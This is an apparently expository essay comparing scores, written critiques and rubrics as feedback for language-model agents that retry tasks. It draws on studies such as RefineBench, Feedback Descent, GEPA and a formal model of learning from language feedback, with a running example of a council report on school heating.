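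A critique can also help without adding knowledge, because examining work is a different task from continuing it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* shows this with Qwen3-4B, which had to finish wrong solutions that a smaller model had begun. On problems it could usually solve, it succeeded 82% of the time when it started afresh but 29% when it took over near the end, where half of its failures ended in the smaller model's wrong answer. Yet when it listed the errors in these partial solutions without knowing the answers, 73% to 81% of the listed errors were real, even where its own continuations almost always failed. The test counted false alarms but not missed errors, and the model was reviewing another model's work, not its own.

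Weak critics often miss errors. Maniparambil and colleagues counted how often a critique quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error. Qwen3-1.7B's critiques did so for 18% to 21% of its own wrong solutions, while GPT-5.2's did so for 57% to 67% of the same solutions. Both models had the correct solution to compare against, so the difference came from how well they used it.

An agent that lacks a fact needs an outside source. Tayal and colleagues point to software tests, error messages and search results, which don't share the model's blind spots. In the heating example, a judge that opens the cited source can see that the gas price isn't there. The agent may still misread an accurate error message and change the wrong part of a program. Many tasks also have no tool that can check the result. A second model helps only if it differs enough from the first. Tayal and colleagues report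 that models with the same biases tend to agree, and that debates between models don't consistently beat simpler methods. Models trained specifically as critics, such as CriticGPT, which finds bugs in code, do better.

Outside knowledge may not help an agent much until someone connects it to the agent's mistake. In the rewriting study, giving the small model the correct answer without a critique lowered its average to 48.7%, below the result of ordinary training, probably because the model learned to state the answer without correcting the steps that led to it. Maniparambil and colleagues similarly found that placing the full correct solution in a model's context barely changed the probabilities of the words after its error, whereas a critique based on that solution clearly lowered them.

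## The case for structured rubrics

A critique covers the faults the judge noticed. If a critique of the school heating report doesn't mention running costs, the agent can't tell whether the judge checked them and was satisfied or never looked. A rubric removes this doubt because the judge has to return a verdict on every criterion. The agent learns which requirements it failed and which parts of the draft to leave alone, and the software can still add up the verdicts to rank drafts and decide when to stop.

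Separate verdicts also make the judge easier to check. Anyone can open a cited source and settle whether criterion 8 is met, whereas a council officer who disagrees with a score of 7/10 has nothing specific to dispute. *Autorubric*, which presents open-source software for this kind of judging, recommends putting each criterion to the judge in a separate request, so that good writing doesn't influence the verdict on the facts. Researchers can then measure the judge's accuracy on each criterion, which can reveal weaknesses that a single accuracy figure would hide. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 70% of the chatbot replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long.

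### From verdicts to a score

*Autorubric* gives a formula for the weighted score that allows negative weights for criteria that describe faults:

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / W₊

Here vᵢ is 1 if the description in criterion i fits the draft and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the weight of the criterion, and W₊ is the sum of the positive weights. The software sets any negative result to 0.

With weights of 5 for each failed criterion and 2 for each of the others, the school report scored 14/29, or 0.48. Suppose the council now decides to penalise a bad citation instead of rewarding good ones. It replaces criterion 8 with a fault, "Cites a source that does not contain the figure attributed to it", and gives it a weight of −5. The positive weights now add up to 24. The draft earns 2 points for each of the seven criteria it meets and loses 5 for the citation:

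score = (14 − 5) / 24 = 0.375

Correcting the citation would raise the score to 14/24, or 0.58. The council's weights have changed, but not the draft or the judge's findings. This is a good reason to show the agent the verdicts and leave the total to the software, and the cut-off at zero is another. A draft that has the bad citation and meets only the page limit comes to (2 − 5)/24, which the software raises to 0. If the agent then explains the technical terms, which is worth another 2 points, the score is still 0, but the list of verdicts shows the improvement.

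### Using failed criteria to rewrite an agent's instructions

*Autorubric* also tested whether failed criteria could improve an agent's standing instructions, which affect every later task. The agent, a small open-weight model called Llama 3.1 8B, reviewed ten scientific papers. Gemini 3 Flash graded each review against ten yes/no criteria, which covered quality, style and efficiency and included a penalty for misrepresenting the paper. The agent scored 0.17 with no instructions and 0.47 with a vague one-line instruction. The software then turned the failed criteria, seven of the ten in one run, into feedback that a second model used to rewrite the instruction.

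One rewrite raised the score to about the level the agent reached with expert-written instructions. The table gives the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

| Instructions | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 (0.44–0.51) | 0.58 (0.52–0.63) |
| Written by an expert | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |
| Rewritten by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |
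| Rewritten by GPT-5.4 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | – |

The rewritten instructions scored clearly higher than the one-line instruction with both judges. Neither result shows that they beat the expert's instructions, since the intervals overlap and the second judge scored the expert's slightly higher. *Autorubric* also cautions that the second judge graded newly written reviews, so the two columns differ in both the judge and the reviews. The intervals were calculated as if repeated reviews of the same ten papers were independent, so they are probably too narrow.

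The experiment did not test how the rewriting model would do if it saw only the total score or only a free-form critique. The original instruction was so vague that much of the gain might have come from just revealing the rubric's contents.

The verdicts on individual criteria show two problems despite the higher total. The share of concise reviews fell from 100% to 50% because the new instructions demanded a more detailed structure. The agent also invented details in 40–60% of its reviews. The new instructions told it to check its statements against the paper, but identifying a fault doesn't help much if the agent can't avoid it.

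### RefineBench

A much larger experiment, *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested rubrics on retries of the same task. It used 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law questions from the California bar exam, essay questions from South Korean universities and advanced mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no items. Some institutions had published checklists for their own problems. For most problems, three language models drafted the checklist from the question and a reference answer, and the researchers revised it by hand. They then removed the 1% of items that GPT-4.1 judged the reference answer to have failed. Experts with doctorates reviewed 854 items and considered 96% of them appropriate.

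Each model had five attempts at each problem. GPT-4.1 checked every attempt against the checklist, and an answer passed only if it met every item. In the self-refinement version, the model received no feedback and could either improve its answer or stop. In the guided version, it received the items it had failed, reworded as instructions. For example, "Does the response accurately…?" became "The response should accurately…". The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

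| Model | First attempt | Fifth, no feedback | Second, guided | Fifth, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

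Without feedback, no model's pass rate changed by more than three points over the five attempts. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third attempts, 19% of all checklist items went from met to failed, while only 8% went from failed to met. A judge that rechecks the whole list each time can catch such regressions, which a critique of the latest draft might miss. With feedback, most of the large models passed nearly everything by the fifth attempt, although the smallest ones often couldn't act on it.

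The guided results probably overstate what a rubric can do in ordinary use, because some checklist items give away the answer. One ecology problem asks which three of eight statements about mimicry and camouflage are correct, and an item on its checklist names them as 1, 4 and 8. A model that failed this item would have received the solution as feedback. Other checklists are more general, so it is unclear how much such leaks contributed to the results. The same checklist supplied both the feedback and the final verdict, so a rising pass rate shows that the models revised their answers to meet the listed criteria, but it isn't independent evidence that the answers got better.

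Lee and colleagues also showed two models the full checklist after the first attempt, without saying which items had failed. This test helps to separate the value of the criteria from the value of the verdicts. The table shows how many answers passed by the fifth attempt.

| What the model saw between attempts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The full checklist, without verdicts | 75.8% | 48.2% |
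| The items it had failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

For both models, roughly two-thirds of the gain came from seeing the criteria, so a developer could get much of the benefit of a rubric by including it in the original task. The verdicts added another 19 points for Gemini and 22 for Llama. Nowicki and Bhat plausibly suggest that the verdicts help because an agent that knows only the criteria is still grading its own work, and it won't reopen a source it has already cited to check that its quotation is exact.

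### Faults that the feedback leaves out

In practice, judges rarely have a complete list of what matters. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a partially guided version, in which the feedback covered half of each checklist and the evaluation covered all of it. In the school heating example, the feedback might cover only criteria 1 to 5. The agent would then learn that the report leaves out the cost of upgrading the electricity supply, but not that it lacks an opposing source and contains a bad citation. If learning about one fault led the agent to reread the whole draft more critically, it might fix the other two as well.

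The models reliably fixed the faults named in the feedback but still struggled with the rest. They seem to find few faults on their own. Over five attempts without feedback, the share of checklist items that Claude Opus 4.1 met rose only from 64.5% to 64.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. When the feedback named every failed item, Claude's share reached 96.6% on the second attempt. A retry loop can therefore make a draft meet every listed criterion while leaving its other faults almost untouched.

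The models seem to struggle mainly with knowing what to fix, since they did much better once they saw the full checklist. But some omissions can't be detected by checking the work more carefully. An agent can find the bad citation by opening the source, but it can only guess that the council wants to hear from an opponent of heat pumps. RefineBench's checklists come largely from reference answers, and another good answer might leave out some of their points. Unaided revision worked better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Bar exam answers follow well-known conventions, which may make their requirements easier to guess.

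### Whether a single score is structurally inadequate

Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim for rubrics in their survey, arguing that scalar rewards are "structurally inadequate" for training modern language models, however well designed. Their claim is about changing a model's weights, but if a single number could not represent quality at all, it would also be inadequate as feedback in retry loops.

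One of their arguments concerns the best responses. A model that scores responses often can't tell excellent ones from merely good ones, and training then rewards whatever accidental features happen to raise the score. The other argument is a theorem from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*. Take any fixed list of criteria c₁ to cₙ. The theorem says that there is some true measure of quality, R, for which

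Cov(R, α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β) = 0

whatever weights α and constant β we choose. Cov is the covariance, which is zero when two quantities show no tendency to rise or fall together. If R is what the user cares about, then no weighted total of the criteria predicts it better than always guessing the average.

In the proof, we represent each criterion as a direction in a space with one dimension for each way responses can differ. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If responses can differ in more than n ways, some direction is at right angles to every criterion, and R could point in that direction.

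For example, suppose the rubric for the heating report has two criteria, "recommends heat pumps" and "recommends gas boilers", and the council wants a report that recommends exactly one of them. Suppose also that equal numbers of drafts recommend only heat pumps, only gas boilers, both and neither. Half of the good drafts and half of the bad ones then recommend heat pumps, and the same is true of gas boilers, so no weighting of the two criteria can separate the good drafts from the bad.

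This theorem, which Gupta and colleagues call the "failure of a fixed finite rubric", shows that every fixed rubric with a weighted total would fail for some possible objective. It doesn't show that scalar scores must fail, because a scalar score doesn't have to be a weighted sum of fixed criteria. If a judge could rate each report exactly as the council would, its scores would match R perfectly.

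Later in the same survey, Chen and colleagues accept that the theorem limits rubrics. They accept that the problem with the best responses does too, since yes/no criteria separate poor work from acceptable work more easily than good work from excellent work. In a retry loop, two drafts that meet all ten criteria both score 1 and the feedback stops, even if one draft is much better.

The best reply to the theorem is to write new criteria for each task. In the theorem, the criteria are fixed first and the objective is then chosen so that they miss it, but a council needs a rubric only for its own objective. In the example, adding the criterion "recommends exactly one option" solves the problem. Gupta and colleagues offer this reply as an informal conjecture. They also describe their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and don't claim that such rubrics do badly in practice.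 When they had language models write criteria for each request before judging the responses, the models did 2.1% better on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, than the previous best comparable method.

A second reply is that the theorem concerns the weighted total, but an agent in a retry loop can also read the individual verdicts. An agent that sees "yes" beside both "recommends heat pumps" and "recommends gas boilers" can notice that its report contradicts itself, which no weighted sum would reveal.

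Using new criteria shifts the difficulty to writing them well. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. Some kinds of quality may also be hard to break into a list. In a study of expert legal work that they cite, rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the true quality ranking, versus 0.91 for comparing answers in pairs.

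### A rubric loop in use

Anthropic's outcomes feature uses the same loop as Nowicki and Bhat, with a rubric and a separate grader. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), agents using the feature had success rates up to 10 points higher than agents in a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Success at producing Word documents rose by 8.4% and PowerPoint presentations by 10.1%. The announcement doesn't describe what the standard loop included, so the gains could come from the rubric, the separate grader or additional rounds of revision.

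Anthropic's documentation advises developers to write criteria that a grader can check, such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values", because vague ones such as "The data looks good" produce inconsistent verdicts. A developer who has no rubric can show Claude an example of good work and ask it to turn its qualities into criteria. If the rubric doesn't fit the task, for instance because the two contradict each other, the retry loop ends with the result "failed".

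Nowicki and Bhat warn that a loosely worded rubric usually leads the grader to approve everything. If the rubric for their brief on car chargers had only required the draft to cover demand charges, the grader could have passed it for having a paragraph on the subject. The actual rubric required a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, so the first draft failed. They prefer a grader that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because the strict one adds an extra round while the lenient one accepts a bad draft and ends the loop. They also recommend telling the grader what to ignore, so that it doesn't send work back over minor points of style.

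Their rubric specifies the form of the feedback. The grader gives the number of items met, then writes one sentence on each failure. For a bad citation, the grader must include what to do about it in that sentence.

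## The case for combining scores with text

After each attempt in a retry loop, the software decides which draft to build on and the agent decides what to change in it. A score suits the first decision because it ranks drafts, and text suits the second because it can describe a fault and a possible fix. Supporters of combining them therefore use a score or a direct comparison to choose which attempt to keep, and a critique or a list of failed criteria to guide the revision.

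Suppose the agent revises the school heating report after a critique. It adds the cost of upgrading the electricity supply, but makes room by cutting the yearly running costs and the explanations of technical terms, so the score falls from 7 to 6. With critiques alone, the agent would continue from this weaker draft and have to restore what it had cut. In a combined loop, the software goes back to the first draft, and the agent keeps the critiques of both drafts. It can then add the missing cost again and make room by cutting something else.

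### Feedback Descent

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a loop built on this division of labour. The loop can improve anything a model can write as text, including computer code and chemical structures.

1. A language model writes a first version from the task description alone.
2. A model acting as the editor reads the best version so far, along with all the feedback collected up to that point, and writes a new version.
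3. An evaluator compares the new version with the best one. It returns a verdict on which is better and a text that explains why and suggests improvements.
4. The software adds this text to the record, whichever version won. If the new version won, the editor works from it in the next round.

The loop can also keep a small set of good candidates instead of one. In the molecule experiment below, the editor saw the ten best so far.

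Lee, Boen and Finn give a mathematical reason to expect text to help. Suppose an attempt can vary in d independent ways, and the software makes N random attempts and keeps the best. In their model, the expected distance from the best possible score shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−2/d). Halving the distance takes twice as many attempts when d is 2, but about a thousand times as many when d is 20. If the software instead follows feedback that points towards improvement on average and has limited errors, the number of rounds needed doesn't depend on d. However, an agent that learns from its earlier scores should do better than the random guessing in this comparison. They offer the argument as motivation, not as a guarantee about real text.

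Their largest experiment searched for molecules that might work as drugs. A docking program, which simulates how a molecule fits into a protein, predicted how strongly each candidate would bind to its target. The score was

s = −V − 10(1 − Q)

where V is the predicted binding energy, which is more negative for stronger binding, and Q rates how drug-like the molecule is from 0 to 1. The loop started from three simple molecules and ran for 1,000 steps on each of six proteins. The table gives the average of the best scores.

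| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Best of 260,155 molecules in an existing database | 9.89 |
| GP-BO, a specialised statistical search | 9.46 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent with only the better/worse verdict | 8.17 |
| Independent attempts without feedback | 8.13 |
| TextGrad, which revises only the latest molecule | 7.89 |
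| Feedback Descent with texts about other molecules | 7.81 |

According to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, Feedback Descent also cut docking runs by an average factor of 3.8 compared with REINVENT. The verdict alone was hardly better than no feedback, and mismatched texts were slightly worse, so the editor must have been using the texts' information about each molecule. But nearly half of the average advantage over the verdict alone came from a single protein, where the score rose from 5.9 to 10.6.

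The texts also contained information that the verdict lacked. The evaluator used chemistry software and databases to report dozens of properties of each molecule and compare it with known compounds. In an example from Stanford AI Lab, this information shows that a molecule binds weakly because it lacks a chemical group to attach it to the protein. Much of the text was a list of measurements. The experiment therefore shows the value of detailed information about each attempt, but can't separate it from the value of putting that information into words. The comparison with REINVENT is also uneven, because the editor had a description of the target protein and general knowledge of chemistry from its training.

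In a second experiment, models wrote code for drawings of four subjects, such as unicorns and city skylines, in five styles. GPT-5-mini compared each pair of drawings in both orders, and a drawing won only if it was picked both times. After five rounds, Feedback Descent's drawings beat those of a model that had seen the judge's full criteria at least 80% of the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style, and tied in the other. So knowing the criteria wasn't enough to produce the best drawing on the first try. But the same kind of judge guided the revisions and picked the winners, so the win rates don't show whether other viewers would agree.

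### GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division of labour to an agent's standing instructions. GEPA first runs the agent on a few tasks. A feedback function returns a score for each task and any text the evaluation produced, such as error messages or failed rubric items. A language model reads the scores, text and transcripts, then rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions score higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds them to a pool and tests them on a larger validation set.

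Most of GEPA's attempts go into this validation, where the scores serve only to choose among sets of instructions. GEPA selects the sets that achieve the best score on at least one validation task and removes any that another set matches or beats on every task. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks, rather than simply taking the set with the highest average. If one set produces council reports with sound citations and another produces complete cost comparisons, both can remain available as starting points for the next revision.

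This selection rule raised the average result of Qwen3-8B on four tasks from 48.8% to 61.3%. With the rest of the loop unchanged, always revising the instructions with the best average score raised it only to 54.9%, because the search kept returning to one early success.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses scores to change the model's weights. Across six tasks, GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average from 45.2% to 54.9%, while GRPO raised it to 48.9%. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task, and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO did better on the AIME mathematics problems, with 38% against GEPA's 32%. These results suggest that text lets a system learn from fewer attempts, but they are weak evidence about scores in a retry loop.

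Feedback Descent did about as well as GEPA when Lee, Boen and Finn used it to write instructions. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 62.4% on four tasks, compared with 61.3% for GEPA. With GPT-4.1 mini, it averaged 66.6%, compared with 67.0%. The two systems choose candidates quite differently, so the general approach doesn't seem to depend on a particular selection rule.

### Three critiques of problems a model kept failing

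Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, studied what text can add once a model has stopped improving from scores. They trained three models on about 4,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. They then asked each model to revise its wrong solutions to the problems it still failed in all four tries, after giving it one of three kinds of feedback.

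The first was a bare statement that the solution was incorrect. The second added the correct answer. The third was a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o. The table shows the share of these problems for which at least one revision was correct.

| Model | Problems failed in all four tries | "Incorrect" | "Incorrect", plus the answer | Step-by-step critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.1% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 55.4% |
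| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.2% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% | 20.0% |

The critiques were far more effective, even though GPT-4o produced usable ones for only 50% to 66% of the wrong solutions. But the critiques came from another model and could contain much of the solution. One example outlines the correct method and ends with the final answer.

The results for the second kind of feedback are puzzling because the models almost never copied the answer they had just read, even though the software checked only the final answer and copying could have let them pass. The models may have largely ignored the short messages, in which case the table partly measures how much they attended to each format.

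The rest of the study presents Critique-GRPO, a training method that changes the models' weights. It similarly uses critiques to produce revised solutions, and uses scores to decide which of them the model should learn from.

### Whether the combination beats text alone

The molecule experiment removes the text and keeps the verdict, so it tests what text adds to selection. Testing what selection adds would require a version in which the editor receives the same feedback but always continues from its latest molecule. Lee, Boen and Finn didn't run this version. TextGrad is the closest to it, but lacks both selection and the record of earlier feedback. Agrawal and colleagues compared selection methods but didn't include a version without selection.

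Several other studies also kept the selection and varied what the reviser read. In *optimize_anything* (2026), when separate scores for each aspect of the work were added, the system reached the same level in about 100 attempts instead of 600, and its final test score rose from 82.5 to 86.3. *Meta-Harness* (2026) found that adding written summaries to the scores barely changed median accuracy, from 34.6% to 34.9%, while full records of what the agent had done raised it to 50.0%. Text that leaves out useful details may therefore add nothing to a score.

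The order of scores and detailed feedback can also matter. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) used GEPA to write instructions for removing personal details from documents, and gave each version of the feedback the same number of attempts. On one dataset, the result was about 0.69 with simple scores, about 0.56 with detailed feedback, and 0.74 with simple scores first and detailed feedback later. All three versions used scores for selection, so this is evidence for combining scores and detailed feedback in what the reviser reads.

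*GRASP* (2026) includes the missing control in its tests of an agent that improves its stored written skills. A model proposes edits to these skills, and the software tests them and accepts only those that pass a check on their scores. On MedAgentBench, a set of tasks involving medical records, the agent succeeded 88.8% of the time. Two other versions used the same amount of computation on tests but did not use the results to select edits. Success fell to 70.8% when the proposing model chose the edit itself and to 67.2% when the choice was random. Selection by score therefore added at least 18 percentage points for the same amount of computation. When the model proposed only one edit at a time and the software accepted every edit, success was 40.1%, about the same as with no stored skills.

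Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found much less benefit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used text feedback to rewrite its own instructions for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In one version, it always adopted the new instructions. In the other, the software tested three candidates and adopted the best only if it beat the current instructions. Selection used more computation but brought no significant improvement in the main comparisons. However, each version with selection had only five trials, so a single comparison could detect only a very large effect.

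The one clear exception was on the logic puzzles, where instructions were worse when the feedback came from a model that rated answers from 0 to 100 than when it came from the correct answers. Selection significantly improved the results with this weaker feedback. This suggests that the two studies differ because selection has little to remove when most revisions are harmless but is essential when many do damage.

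Both studies concern instructions or skills for later tasks. For retries of a single task, *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) tested a check for whether a program needed revising. The first drafts solved 95.1% of the problems. A cautious revision prompt raised this to 96.3% without the check, but adding the check blocked two successful repairs and left the rate at 95.1%. When the prompt instead forced a rewrite every time, success without the check fell to 66.5%. The check was hardly needed when the revision prompt was cautious, though it was applied before revision and was not used to choose between finished versions.

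A score can help to choose between finished attempts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model to rate the work of coding agents. Choosing the highest-rated of eight attempts raised success by 15.9 points over a random choice, on the tasks where the choice could matter. For writing, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had an independent critic rate revisions that a judge had accepted or rejected. The critic preferred about 70% of the accepted revisions to the earlier drafts, compared with 51% to 52% of the rejected ones. The judge was useful, but it also rejected many improvements. *SAGE* (2026) points out that noisy scores can also cause the opposite mistake, leading the software to keep a revision that scored well by luck.

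When the software accepts or rejects a revision as a whole, even a correct rejection can discard useful changes. *EVISKILL* (2026) took rejected revisions of an agent's skills, had GPT-5.5 pick up to three promising edits from each, and found that some of these smaller sets improved the agent's performance. In the heating example, going back to the first draft restores the running costs but also removes the new section on the electricity supply. The agent can recover that section only if its record still includes the rejected draft or the critique that prompted the addition.

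## How much each form of feedback can tell the agent

We can compare scores, critiques and rubrics in bits, the unit of information theory. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A message chosen from M possibilities can carry at most log₂ M bits, so a pass/fail verdict carries at most 1 bit and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 at most about 3.3. A rubric with ten yes/no criteria carries at most 10 bits, because its verdicts can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns.

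Text can carry far more information than a score. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), who trained models on written advice instead of scores in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, calculated the limit for a text of 1,024 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17.2 bits and the whole text up to about 17,600, over 5,000 times the capacity of a 1–10 score.

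Ye and colleagues point out that this is a theoretical maximum and doesn't measure how much the text helps. A string of 1,024 random tokens would reach the maximum but be useless. Real prose is much more predictable, and most of a critique may repeat what the agent already knows.

### What scores and verdicts carry in practice

Adding up the verdicts in a rubric of ten pass/fail items discards most of their information. A total of 7/10 could come from 120 different patterns of passes and fails, and 5/10 from 252, while 10/10 can come from only one. If all 1,024 patterns were equally likely, the total would carry on average 2.7 of the 10 bits in the separate verdicts.

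Judges also use fewer levels than a scale offers. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. On a 0–100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and at least three-quarters of their scores were multiples of five. They also used some values much more than others, so their scores carried only as much information as 7 to 12 equally used levels would. That is about 3 bits, compared with 6.7 if they had used all 101 values equally. Scores on a 1–5 scale carried as much information as 3.3 to 4.4 equally used levels.

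This matters for software that keeps the best of several drafts. When the judges could only accept or reject, the best answers to a prompt tied 77–78% of the time, so the software would have had to pick one at random. On the 0–100 scale, they tied 40–47% of the time. Gondara and colleagues note that collecting several judgements of each answer would produce finer scores.

Some judges use even less of the scale. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps, and all 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Such a score carries at most 1 bit of information. The model's written justifications were still coherent legal analyses, so a student or an agent could have learned more from them than from the number. But all 25 judges in *JudgeSense* (2026) used at least four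 points of a five-point scale when they graded coherence.

Rubrics can also give the agent less information than their number of criteria suggests, because verdicts on different criteria are often correlated. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) examined 210 attempts at consulting tasks and concluded that its five criteria probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. If a judge almost always passes or fails two criteria together, the agent learns little from the second verdict.

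Feedback that carries little information can still help the agent a lot. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, so picking the best of eight drafts conveys at most 3 bits. If one draft is excellent and the other seven are poor, that choice helps the agent more than a long critique of a poor draft.

### Information the agent can use

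Suppose the council gives the ten criteria of its rubric weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. The heating report, which fails criteria 4, 6 and 8, would score 855 out of 1,023. No other pattern of verdicts gives this total, so an agent that knows the weights can work out every verdict from the score. Without the weights, the agent learns only that the score is fairly high.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the same point with encrypted messages. In the standard theory, an intercepted message contains a great deal of information about an opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt it, so the paper defines information relative to what a particular reader can compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a related measure of the structure that a reader with limited computing power can extract, and cautions that this structure may be irrelevant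 to the reader's task. For example, an agent may fully understand a comment on the report's punctuation and still not know what the council wants.

### A formal model of learning from feedback

*Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of when an agent can learn from text. The agent retries a task, and each attempt has a reward between 0 and 1 that the agent never sees. In the heating example, the reward would be the report's value to the council, which the agent would have to infer from the comments.

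The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the task. Each is detailed enough to determine how good any attempt would be and what feedback that attempt would receive. One hypothesis might be that the council wants only a comparison of costs, and another that it also wants to hear from opponents of the switch.

A hypothesis verifier compares each hypothesis with the feedback and returns 0 if they are consistent, or a penalty of up to 1 if they conflict. For example, if the judge asks for an opposing source, the verifier penalises the hypothesis that the council cares only about costs. A language model can act as the verifier, which only has to decide whether a comment fits a hypothesis, not predict the judge's exact words.

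The model also requires the feedback to be unbiased, meaning that, on average, the true hypothesis must fit the feedback at least as well as any other. Individual comments can be misleading, as long as their errors don't consistently favour a false hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a task is to learn by its "transfer eluder dimension". Suppose an agent has feedback on several attempts and is considering another. The new attempt's reward is uncertain if at least two hypotheses that fit the feedback predict different rewards for it. Otherwise, the feedback already determines the reward. The dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of attempts in which each attempt's reward is uncertain given the feedback on the earlier ones.

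In the formal definition, the feedback on attempts a₁ to aₙ settles the value of a new attempt a, within a tolerance ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σ Δᵢ(η, η′) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r(a, η) − r(a, η′)| ≤ ε

r(a, η) is the reward that η predicts for a, and Δᵢ is the average amount by which η's penalty on attempt i would exceed the lowest possible if η′ were true. The first condition therefore selects pairs that the feedback can barely distinguish, and the second requires their predicted rewards for the new attempt to agree.

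Random text never rules out a hypothesis, so its dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove that when feedback distinguishes hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do, the dimension is no larger than for learning from rewards alone. This result is the mathematical basis for expecting richer feedback to help.

### Counting attempts on a hidden solution

To illustrate the dimension, Xu and colleagues consider a problem whose only correct solution has L steps, with S options for each step. The table's middle column gives their results for four kinds of feedback. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives a direct count of the attempts an agent could need with five steps and ten options per step. This count includes the final, successful attempt and assumes that the agent remembers all the feedback.

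| Feedback after a failed attempt | Growth of the dimension | Most attempts needed, 5 steps with 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 46 |
| Position of the first wrong step and its correction | L | 6 |
| The full correct solution | Constant | 2 |

If a task has five steps, each with ten options and one correct choice, an agent told only whether it passed or failed may have to try all 10⁵ combinations. If the feedback also identifies the first wrong step, each failure rules out one option for that step. Each step has nine wrong options, so the agent can fail at most 45 times. If the feedback also corrects the step, the agent fails at most once per step. If the feedback gives the full solution, the agent only has to copy it.

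A pass/fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, and only when both outcomes are equally likely. The agent's first guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, so the agent learns almost nothing from being told that it failed. On average, the first verdict carries about 0.0002 bits. This is why finding the hidden solution can take 100,000 attempts, even though the solution contains only 16.6 bits.

We can extend the table to two kinds of feedback that Xu and colleagues leave out. If the judge returns a verdict on every step, as with a rubric, the agent can test a new option at all the wrong steps at once, so it needs at most ten attempts. In a closely related example from their paper, the agent guesses a hidden string of zeros and ones and learns which digits it got right. The dimension is then 1, because each wrong digit has only one alternative and a single attempt reveals the whole string.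 With pass/fail feedback, the difficulty grows as 2ᴸ.

Now suppose the judge gives only a scalar score, the number of correct steps. The agent can change one step at a time and see whether the score rises. After the first attempt, it needs at most nine changes for each of the five steps, so at most 46 attempts in all. The score therefore works as well as naming the first wrong step, even though it doesn't show which steps are wrong.

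A cleverer agent can do better. This puzzle is a version of Mastermind, the board game in which one player guesses a hidden row of colours, with feedback only on how many are in the right place. *Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Number of Queries* (2013) cites a formula by Goodrich for the number of guesses that are always enough. In our notation it is

L⌈log₂ S⌉ + ⌈(2 − 1/S)L⌉ + S

where the brackets mean rounding up. For five steps with ten options, it gives 40. For 100 steps with 100 options, it gives 999, whereas an agent that learns only the position of the first wrong step could need 9,901. That agent learns nothing about the later steps until it has fixed the earlier ones, while a count reflects all the steps at once.

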